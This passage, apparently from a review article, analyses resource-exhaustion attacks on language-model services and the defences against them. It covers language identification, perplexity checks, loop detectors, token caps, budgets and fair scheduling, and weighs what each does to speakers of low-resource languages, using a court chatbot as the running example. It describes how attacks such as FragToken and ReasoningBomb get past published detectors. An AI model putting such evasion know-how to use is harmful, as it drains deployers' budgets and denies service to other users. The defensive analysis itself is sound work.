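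However, an effect this small does little damage. An ordinary request to the court's chatbot costs 0.37 cents, so a 2.8% increase adds about 0.01 cents. A deployer who pays by the token wouldn't pay the increase at all. By the time the operator has collected 3,900 affected requests, the increase has cost about 41 cents. The requests themselves have cost about $15, and would have cost nearly as much in English.

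Smaller effects do more total damage before they become detectable, because halving the effect quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. A rise of 0.1% would cost about $11 before the operator could detect it. But that would take 3.1 million requests, equal to 31 months of the court's normal traffic, and anyone counting requests would notice the extra traffic first.

A positive result can occur without an attack. An operator who runs the test daily at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. The test also shows only that requests have become more expensive, which can happen when visitors start asking harder questions.

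### Recognising the language

Language identification programs typically compare short sequences of letters in a text with those they have learned for each language. They run quickly on an ordinary processor, so an operator can check every request before the model processes it.

Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, tested eight such programs on five collections of text. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the program finds most of the text in a language and rarely gives other text the same label. The table shows two of the collections. FLORES consists of formal sentences, and SMOL is a more varied collection of mostly low-resource languages:

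| Program | FLORES, all languages | FLORES, rarest languages | SMOL, all languages | SMOL, rarest languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangDetect | 21.4 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| fastText | 85.6 | 74.7 | 42.4 | 17.5 |
| GlotLID | 93.3 | 87.1 | 64.6 | 55.3 |

LangDetect does badly because it covers only 24 languages. On the FLORES languages it covers, it scores 99.7. The fastText figures are harder to interpret because Ojo and colleagues list fastText as supporting 99 of the 201 languages in FLORES, which would limit its average over all 201 to about 49. They may have used a version that covers more languages.

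Other tests also suggest that published accuracy figures are too high for real users. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and found that existing tests overestimate accuracy on such text for many languages. They used one program to remove stray English lines from the collection, but had to exempt Irish, Shona and three other languages because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English.

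Much of the problem lies in the training text. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that only Bible translations were available for about 1,500 low-resource languages in GlotLID's collection. A question about court fees looks very different from a Bible verse. A request may also be very short, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines of fewer than ten characters because they saw little sense in identifying the language of such short lines.

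It is easier for a court to check whether a question is in Italian than to identify its language. The script alone shows that Farsi isn't Italian, even to a program that has never seen Farsi. Grecanico in Latin letters is harder, because a program that doesn't cover it might label it Italian. The Apulian dialect would be harder still. Sentences that mix two languages are also difficult. In the *DIVERS-Bench* tests, the five programs with reported results rarely identified both languages, and the best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish.

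Naming a rare language reliably is difficult even with few errors, because other languages make up nearly all the traffic. *ConLID* (2025), which describes another identification program, gives the usual definition of the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = false labels ÷ all texts that are not in the language

GlotLID's average false-positive rate on SMOL was 0.07%. Suppose the court receives 100,000 questions, of which 20 are in Grecanico. At that rate, GlotLID would also label about 70 other questions as Grecanico, so at most 22% of its Grecanico labels would be correct. *What Language is This?* (2026) warns of the same problem in collecting web text, where wrongly labelled lines can outnumber correct ones.

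### Perplexity and tokens per byte

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some detectors reject prompts with very high perplexity, which catches the incoherent text that attacks such as Engorgio use.

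*The Threat Model Is Backwards* treats text in low-resource languages as high-perplexity text, but this isn't always true when perplexity is measured per token. An N'Ko letter usually takes two single-byte tokens, the first always the same. Suppose a model has learned this but assigns equal probability to 30 possible next letters. The first byte then has a probability of nearly 1 and the second a probability of 1/30, so the perplexity per token is the square root of 30, or about 5.5. An English text could have a higher perplexity, such as 20 per token, even though the model handles it well.

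N'Ko has lower perplexity than English per token, but higher perplexity per byte or per letter. At four bytes per token, the English text's perplexity of 20 falls to about 2.1 per byte, while N'Ko stays at 5.5 per byte and reaches 30 per letter. Grecanico would probably have high perplexity either way, because its fragments are familiar from Italian but appear in unfamiliar combinations. An operator who sets the threshold using Italian questions can't assume the same false-alarm rate for Farsi or Grecanico.

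Tokens per byte is simpler to calculate, since it needs only the tokenizer. N'Ko stands out, at 1 token per byte compared with about 0.25 for English, but Farsi may not. If a Farsi question has twice as many tokens as the English version and 1.8 times as many bytes, it has 0.28 tokens per byte, almost the same as English. Tokens per character would show the difference, because a Farsi letter counts as one character but takes two bytes. Both measures would also flag harmless text that the tokenizer splits into many short tokens, such as long serial numbers.

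### What published detectors catch

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* divides excessive output into two types. In "overthinking", the answer stays on topic and eventually ends but is needlessly long. In "unbounded drift", the output strays from the task or gets stuck in a loop. An ordinary answer in Farsi fits neither type, because it has a normal length but takes more tokens to write. Detectors for loops or rambling would therefore not flag it.

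The most useful comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested five checks alongside FragToken, their method for making a model write in smaller tokens. They used 50 queries from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions:

- Perplexity flags a prompt above 174 per token.
- ONION deletes one word at a time and flags the prompt if a deletion makes the rest much easier to predict.
- The repetition check looks for repeated three-token sequences in the answer.
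- Two checks based on RecurrentDetector look at the model's internal activity for signs of a loop. One measures similarity, and the other uses a small neural network.

The table shows the percentage of requests that each check flagged:

| Requests | Perplexity | ONION | Repetition | Loop similarity | Loop network | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
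| Plain request for detail | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Engorgio | 100 | 52 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 100 |
| LoopLLM | 24 | 68 | 42 | 22 | 42 | 92 |
| Model trained to repeat | 8 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FragToken | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The checks work well against strange prompts and repetitive answers. They don't separate a plain request for detail from an ordinary request, even though the request for detail used far more tokens. The difference between 24% and 22% is one request out of 50. FragToken also passes the checks, because the question and the answer look normal.

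False alarms are a serious problem. Each check alone flags about 5% of ordinary requests, but the five together flag 22%. This is close to the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) expected if the checks raised false alarms independently.

The results are probably optimistic as well. Wang and colleagues set most of the thresholds using the same ordinary requests they used to measure false alarms, and trained the loop network on LoopLLM and repeating-model answers from the same test. With only 50 requests, a measured false-alarm rate of 4% is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%.

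None of the queries was in a rare language. A question in Farsi or Grecanico should pass the repetition check if the answer is normal, but it may or may not pass the perplexity check.

In their simulated service, Miao and colleagues found that loop detection reduced the number of requests running at once from 17.4 to 9.1, and monitoring for excessive reasoning reduced it to 6.2. Both detectors respond to the model's behavior, so they could also stop a repetition loop that began with an honest question in a rare language.

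### Predicted length and cost per account

An operator can also estimate how long an answer should be and compare the estimate with the actual length. NHI Mgmt Group describes a method from the security company Protect AI that predicts the length from the prompt before generation starts. The method sorts requests into broad classes, from "mid" to "ultra-long", because the same prompt can lead to answers of different lengths and exact predictions are unreliable. NHI Mgmt Group reports no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

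Such a predictor has to account for the language. If it was trained on English and predicts a 300-token answer to a question about opening hours, an ordinary answer in a language with a premium of three will take 900 tokens and look suspicious. Multiplying the prediction by the premium removes this false alarm, and a 4,096-token answer would still stand out.

Each account's average cost per request has the same problem. A visitor who writes and gets answers in a language with a premium of three costs 2.7 times as much per question as an English speaker, and so does an attacker using that language. The number of requests per account distinguishes them better. If an attacker sent 62,000 questions from 100 accounts, each account would send 620, while a real visitor to a court's website might ask five.

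This only works if the operator can tell users apart. Coralogix points out that when several customers share one provider key, the bill doesn't show who caused the cost unless the service attaches an identifier to each request. A public chatbot without accounts has to rely on weaker identifiers, such as network addresses, which many people in an office or library may share.

### From an unusual language to a hostile request

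Even a perfect language identification program gives mostly wrong answers when an operator uses it to find attackers. Suppose 5,000 honest and 500 hostile questions arrive in Farsi, and the program flags all of them:

share of flags that are right = hostile requests flagged ÷ all requests flagged = 500 ÷ 5,500 = 9%

The other 91% of flags fall on people who simply write in Farsi. If the program also mistakenly flags some questions in other languages, the share of correct flags falls below 9%.

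A second check helps only if it flags hostile requests more often than honest ones. This table applies the combined rates from the FragToken tests to the same 5,500 questions, assuming that they hold in Farsi:

| Second check | Hostile requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| All five, if the attacker asks for detailed answers | 120 | 1,100 | 10% |
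| All five, if the attacker uses LoopLLM | 460 | 1,100 | 29% |

The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of hostile requests for each honest one:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

An attacker and a real visitor can send the same ordinary question in a rare language, so any program that reads only the question will have equal detection and false-alarm rates. *The Threat Model Is Backwards* makes a related objection, that the preprint defines hostile text by its distance from a model's knowledge or predictions rather than by anything in the text itself.

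A sudden increase in the number of requests can be more informative than their language. If the court normally receives five Grecanico questions a month and then receives 505, most of the extra 500 probably have a common cause. It might be an attack, a school project or a faulty program resending the same question. To find out, the operator would have to look at who sent the questions and when.

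## Which defences limit the cost, and what do they do to speakers of rare languages?

Caps on input and output tokens limit the cost of a single request, while budgets limit the total across requests. When these limits count tokens, people whose languages need more tokens get less text. Rejecting unexpected languages shuts out their speakers and hardly slows an attacker, who can ask for long answers in an expected language. Better tokenizers lower the cost without shortening anyone's answer, but they usually require a new model.

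### Limits on input and output

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a costly stage, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it. Their main example is object-detection software, which draws many overlapping boxes around each object and compares them to remove duplicates. Limiting the number of boxes that enter the comparison reduces the work, but limiting the final number saves nothing if the software has already made all the comparisons.

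In a language model, an output cap limits both results and work during decode, because each token takes one step. It doesn't limit prefill. If the court's chatbot accepted a pasted text of 50,000 tokens, reading it would cost 10 cents at Sonnet 5.5 prices, even if the answer were one word. The deployer therefore needs both caps:

maximum cost per request = standing instructions + input cap × input price + output cap × output price

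With the instructions cached, a 50,000-token input and a 4,096-token answer cost 14.15 cents. Capping each at 1,000 tokens lowers the maximum to 1.25 cents. An attacker would then need about 50,000 requests instead of 4,500 to use up the remaining $630 of the court's monthly budget. The input cap has to include earlier turns of the conversation, since the model processes those again.

For models that reason before answering, the output cap also has to cover hidden reasoning. Operators can encourage shorter reasoning, but Gu and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee a maximum. In the studies they review, asking a model to reason concisely cut responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. The CoT-Valve training method shortened reasoning on school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%. An attacker may still find a prompt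 that prolongs the reasoning. Only a program that stops generation at a set number of tokens enforces a firm limit, and this may stop the model before it reaches an answer.

A cap works without identifying the attacker, which is a considerable advantage because ReasoningBomb, an attack on reasoning models, got past the detectors in its tests at least 98% of the time. But a cap also cuts off legitimate requests that need more than the limit, and people who write in languages with a high tokenization premium reach it sooner.

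### Tokens, characters or words

Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens in English and the deployer sets the output cap at 500. In a language with a premium of three, the same answer needs 1,500 tokens, so the cap cuts it off after a third of its content. The missing part might include a deadline or an address.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found this problem when they trained models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, which made the same token cap about 2.4 times as tight, so they measured reasoning length in words. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 tests, even when the question was in Greek. After training, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. A cap on reasoning tokens can therefore become more restrictive when developers improve a model's support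 for a language.

A deployer could limit characters or words instead. At about four characters per token and 0.75 words per token, a 500-token English answer has around 2,000 characters or 375 words. The table shows what happens in a language that needs three times as many tokens for the same answer, the same number of characters and 30% fewer words:

| Limit on the answer | Text the reader gets | Output tokens the deployer pays for |
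|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | One third | 500 |
| 2,000 characters | All of it | 1,500 |
| 375 words | All of it, with room for about 110 more words | 1,500 |

When a language needs more tokens for the same text, a token limit gives the reader a shorter answer. If the limit counts characters or words instead, the deployer pays for the extra tokens. On a fixed budget, the money may then run out early and leave other visitors without service.

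Character and word limits also treat languages unequally. Chinese fits more content into each character than English does, and Zulu fits more into each word. Thai doesn't put spaces between words, so a program needs another way to count them. These limits also protect less well against an attack. In a script with three bytes per character, 2,000 characters can take up to 6,000 tokens, and a word can be any length. A reasonable compromise is to set a character limit on the text readers see and a higher token cap as a safeguard.

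Giving everyone full-length answers can add little to the bill. With a premium of three on both question and answer, an ordinary request to the court costs 0.64 cents more than in English. If 1,000 of the month's 100,000 questions were in such a language, answering them in full would add $6.40. Setting a high cap on answer length adds no cost when answers end well before reaching it.

A tight cap on answer length may raise the bill. If the user asks the model to continue, the service must reprocess the earlier text. At Sonnet 5.5 prices, a 1,500-token answer to a 300-token question costs 1.61 cents in one response. Split into three 500-token responses, it costs about 2.13 cents, assuming the service caches the instructions but not the conversation.

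### Budgets and access

A budget per account limits how much one person can spend over many requests. It has the same fairness problem if it counts tokens. A daily budget of 8,000 tokens covers 20 English questions and answers at 400 tokens each, but only six in a language with a premium of three. (This leaves out the standing instructions, which are the same for everyone.)

An attacker can get around account budgets by opening more accounts. A budget for the whole service prevents this, but it can also shut out honest users. Gu and colleagues describe a test of Bounded Escalation, a system that controls when small devices may pass difficult inputs to a shared server. The system gave each source a budget and reserved capacity for logged-in users, but neither measure limited the total work from a flood of fake identities. Adding an overall limit for users without a login cut the 99th-percentile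 delay for legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the system then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests made without a login, up from 2.8%. The test didn't involve a language model, but a public chatbot without accounts faces the same difficulty.

Requiring a login on a private server prevents the worst case in Caria's preprint, in which anyone on the internet can use an Ollama installation. Owners can also limit the answer length and how long an idle model stays in memory. At the preprint's assumed 150 watts, reducing the answer from 4,096 to 1,000 tokens and the idle time from 300 to 60 seconds cuts the energy from 46.6 to 10.8 watt-hours. The shorter idle time makes the next visitor more likely to wait while the model loads. Ollama lets a request set both values, so the owner needs a program in front of the server to enforce the limits.

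Akamai, a cloud company, recommends limiting the number of requests a self-hosted server admits, capping the length of each request, and keeping the queue outside the program that runs the model. Otherwise the server may keep reporting success while the delay grows until the service is unusable.

Official guidance recommends many of the same controls. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for language model applications. It recommends limits on input size, quotas per user, timeouts and monitoring of resource use. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists "cost harvesting" in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, and recommends restricting the number and rate of queries. Those restrictions do little against a few queries that produce very long answers. Gu and colleagues use a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards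 institute, to classify these attacks as violations of availability, but the taxonomy doesn't specify what limits to set. A size limit based on English can be too tight for other languages, so operators have to check it themselves.

### Sharing a busy server by work done

Many servers process requests in order of arrival, so one user who sends a large number of requests can delay everyone else. A limit on requests per minute reduces the problem but wastes capacity when the server is quiet. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, propose a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which keeps a running total of the work it has done for each client:

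1. A new request joins the queue. If its sender has nothing else waiting, the scheduler raises the sender's total to at least the lowest total among the clients already waiting. This prevents people from saving up capacity while they are away.
2. When memory becomes free, the scheduler chooses the client with the lowest total and takes that client's oldest request. It adds one point for each input token and repeats this step until the next request doesn't fit.
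3. After each decoding step, the scheduler adds two points for every token it has just generated for a client. It doesn't need to know in advance how long the answer will be.
4. When a request finishes, it frees its memory and the scheduler can admit another.

An English question of 100 tokens with a 300-token answer adds 700 points to a visitor's total. Suppose one visitor has 4,000 points and another, who has been flooding the server, has 9,000. Seven such answers bring the first visitor to 8,900 points, and an eighth brings them to 9,600, so the second visitor then has the lower total.

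Sheng and colleagues tested VTC with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A10G GPU. They used ten minutes of real conversations, divided among 27 clients with very different request rates. To measure unfairness, they added up how far each client fell behind the best-served one, without counting work the client hadn't requested:

| Scheduling method | Tokens per second | Largest service gap |
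|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 777 | 760 |
| At most 5 requests per minute per client | 340 | 144 |
| At most 30 requests per minute per client | 747 | 694 |
| VTC | 779 | 368 |

VTC halved the largest gap without reducing the server's output. The strictest request limit produced a smaller gap, but the server processed less than half as many tokens.

They also proved a limit on the difference in service between any two clients who always have requests waiting:

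largest difference = 2 × the larger of (input weight × longest input) and (output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

With the weights above and room for 10,000 tokens, the difference can't exceed 40,000 points, or 20,000 output tokens, however long the server runs. This limit is loose, since 20,000 output tokens is about 67 ordinary answers.

VTC protects other users from delay but doesn't limit spending, because a server with free capacity processes everything the attacker sends. It also depends on telling clients apart. If ten real clients and an attacker with one account are all waiting, the attacker gets about 9% of the capacity, but with 90 accounts the attacker gets 90%.

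Counting tokens also disadvantages speakers of rare languages. If their language needs three times as many tokens as English, the same question and answer add 2,100 points instead of 700, so on a full server they get a third as much text as English speakers. VTC can give clients different weights. If one of ten clients has a weight of three, that client gets 25% of the capacity and the others get about 8% each instead of 10%. The operator could use these weights to equalise the amount of text, but an attacker writing in the same language would benefit too.

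Token totals are only an approximate measure of work. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many short requests and a few long ones can have the same total but differ in delay and GPU use. Its scheduler also accounts for waiting time, GPU use and throughput. Compared with VTC, it reduced time to first token by up to 60% and improved fairness by 13% on the paper's own measure. It relies on predicting the length of each answer, so it might treat a language unfairly if the predictor was trained on little text in that language.

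*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Duru, a scheduler that measures fairness by time instead of tokens. Duru compares how long an agent's work takes on the shared server with how long it would take alone, and gives priority to agents that have fallen behind their fair share. An agent that needs three times as many tokens would also take longer alone, so the extra length doesn't count as unfair delay. In tests on three models, Duru reduced the slowdown at the 99th percentile (the level that only the worst-affected 1% exceed) by 44.4% on average. Its throughput was between 92% and 127% of the best existing system's. However, Duru doesn't cap how much work an agent can request.

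### The dispute over language gates

Caria recommends a language gate, which rejects questions in unexpected languages before they reach the GPU. *The Threat Model Is Backwards* describes the preprint's example, a court chatbot for Italian users that would refuse questions in Grecanico and Farsi.

There are good reasons to consider a gate for a single-purpose chatbot. The check takes little compute, the budget is fixed, and the court may have tested the chatbot only in Italian. A wrong answer about a legal deadline could do more harm than immediately referring the visitor to a person who can help. The case is weaker for a general public service, and the critics object that Caria recommends gates much more widely, as a requirement when vulnerable public bodies buy AI systems.

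A gate would do little to limit cost, because an attacker could ask for detailed answers in Italian instead and use up the court's budget almost as quickly. The gate would also have to detect Grecanico, which language-identification programs may misclassify as Italian.

The critics' strongest objection is that a gate shuts out people who already get poor service from language models. This harm is immediate and doesn't depend on the critics' other argument, which concerns training data. Rejected questions never enter the records that developers use for training, they argue, so future models would be trained on even less text in these languages. This could contribute to "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose rare words and languages first. The critics describe this part of their argument as an extrapolation. One court's rejected questions would make no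 noticeable difference to a training set, and many deployers' records are never used for training.

The critics accept that a court might translate unexpected languages, place them in a queue, limit their rate or pass them to another model. Take the earlier example of 5,500 questions in Farsi, of which 500 are hostile. With a premium of two, each costs 0.69 cents to answer:

| Response | Total cost | Effect on the 5,000 honest visitors |
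|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | $37.95 | Full answer |
| Translate with a cheaper model | $22.55 | Full answer, with a risk of mistranslation |
| Cap answers at 300 tokens | $21.45 | Half the answer |
| Place in a slower queue | $37.95 | Full answer after a longer wait |
| Reject | Almost nothing | No answer |

Rejecting all the questions saves about $38, but only $3.45 of that comes from the hostile ones. In the translation row, Haiku 5.5 translates the question into a language that takes less text, Sonnet 5.5 answers in that language, and Haiku translates the answer back. This costs less than answering directly in Farsi because Haiku's tokens are cheap. For Grecanico, the translation may be too unreliable for legal information.

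A public body may also have a legal duty to serve some of these languages. Italy's Law 482 of 1999 protects twelve historical language minorities, including Greek speakers. In the municipalities where the protection applies, people may use their language in public offices and before a justice of the peace, and public bodies must provide staff who can answer in it. The law doesn't mention chatbots, but a court whose chatbot rejects prompts in Grecanico would find this harder to justify in those parts of Calabria than in Milan. The law doesn't protect Farsi or the Apulian dialect. A 2010 EU directive gives suspects who don't speak the language of criminal proceedings a right to interpretation and translation, but it doesn't cover general questions, such as those about opening hours.

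### Shrinking the premium itself

Better tokenizers would remove much of the conflict between limiting costs and serving everyone. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, tried adding tokens to an existing model without retraining it. They gave single tokens to characters that the tokenizer had split into several.

To find an embedding for each new token, Churchill and Skiena ran the character's original tokens through part of Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the results. They then estimated which single embedding would produce a similar result at that point. In 12 languages, the model's final internal states for whole sentences were often similar before and after the change. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would answer equally well or use the new tokens when writing.

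This repair helps most when the tokenizer splits text into single bytes. Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 15 times as many tokens as English on the Llama 3 tokenizer, a higher premium than any Somide measured in African languages. Shan letters take three bytes each, so one token per letter could reduce the premium to about five times at best. N'Ko letters take two bytes each, so the premium for N'Ko could fall by about half. Grecanico written in Latin letters would gain nothing, since the tokenizer already has a token for each letter.

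In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) make a larger change by designing the tokenizer for many languages from the start. A tokenizer normally joins letters in a fixed order, so pieces learned from English can prevent longer Finnish pieces from forming. Their method adds one language at a time and learns new joins from the pieces that already exist. Each language gets a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, which the model can use alone or with the vocabularies of other languages.

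The table shows how many tokens several tokenizers need compared with one trained only on the language in question. These figures are not premiums over English:

| Language | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 | Modular tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| Nepali | 2.43 | 4.15 | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| Sinhala | 6.68 | 5.38 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Telugu | 7.40 | 6.33 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

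The modular tokenizer also reduced the time to process text. Telugu took 6.6 to 8.2 times as long with the Qwen 3 tokenizer as with a dedicated Telugu tokenizer, depending on model size, but only 0.99 to 1.04 times as long with the modular one.

Using a separate vocabulary for each language requires knowing which language the text is in, but a large model can keep all the vocabularies active with little extra processing time. The full vocabulary added 7% to the processing time of a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 58% for one with half a billion. The method has to be part of the model's original training, and text in a language that the developers leave out may still take many tokens.

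Deployers can't change the tokenizer of a commercial model, but they can compare tokenizers before choosing a model. According to Somide's figures, Amharic speakers can get almost four times as much text from Gemma 4 as from Llama 3.1 under the same output cap.
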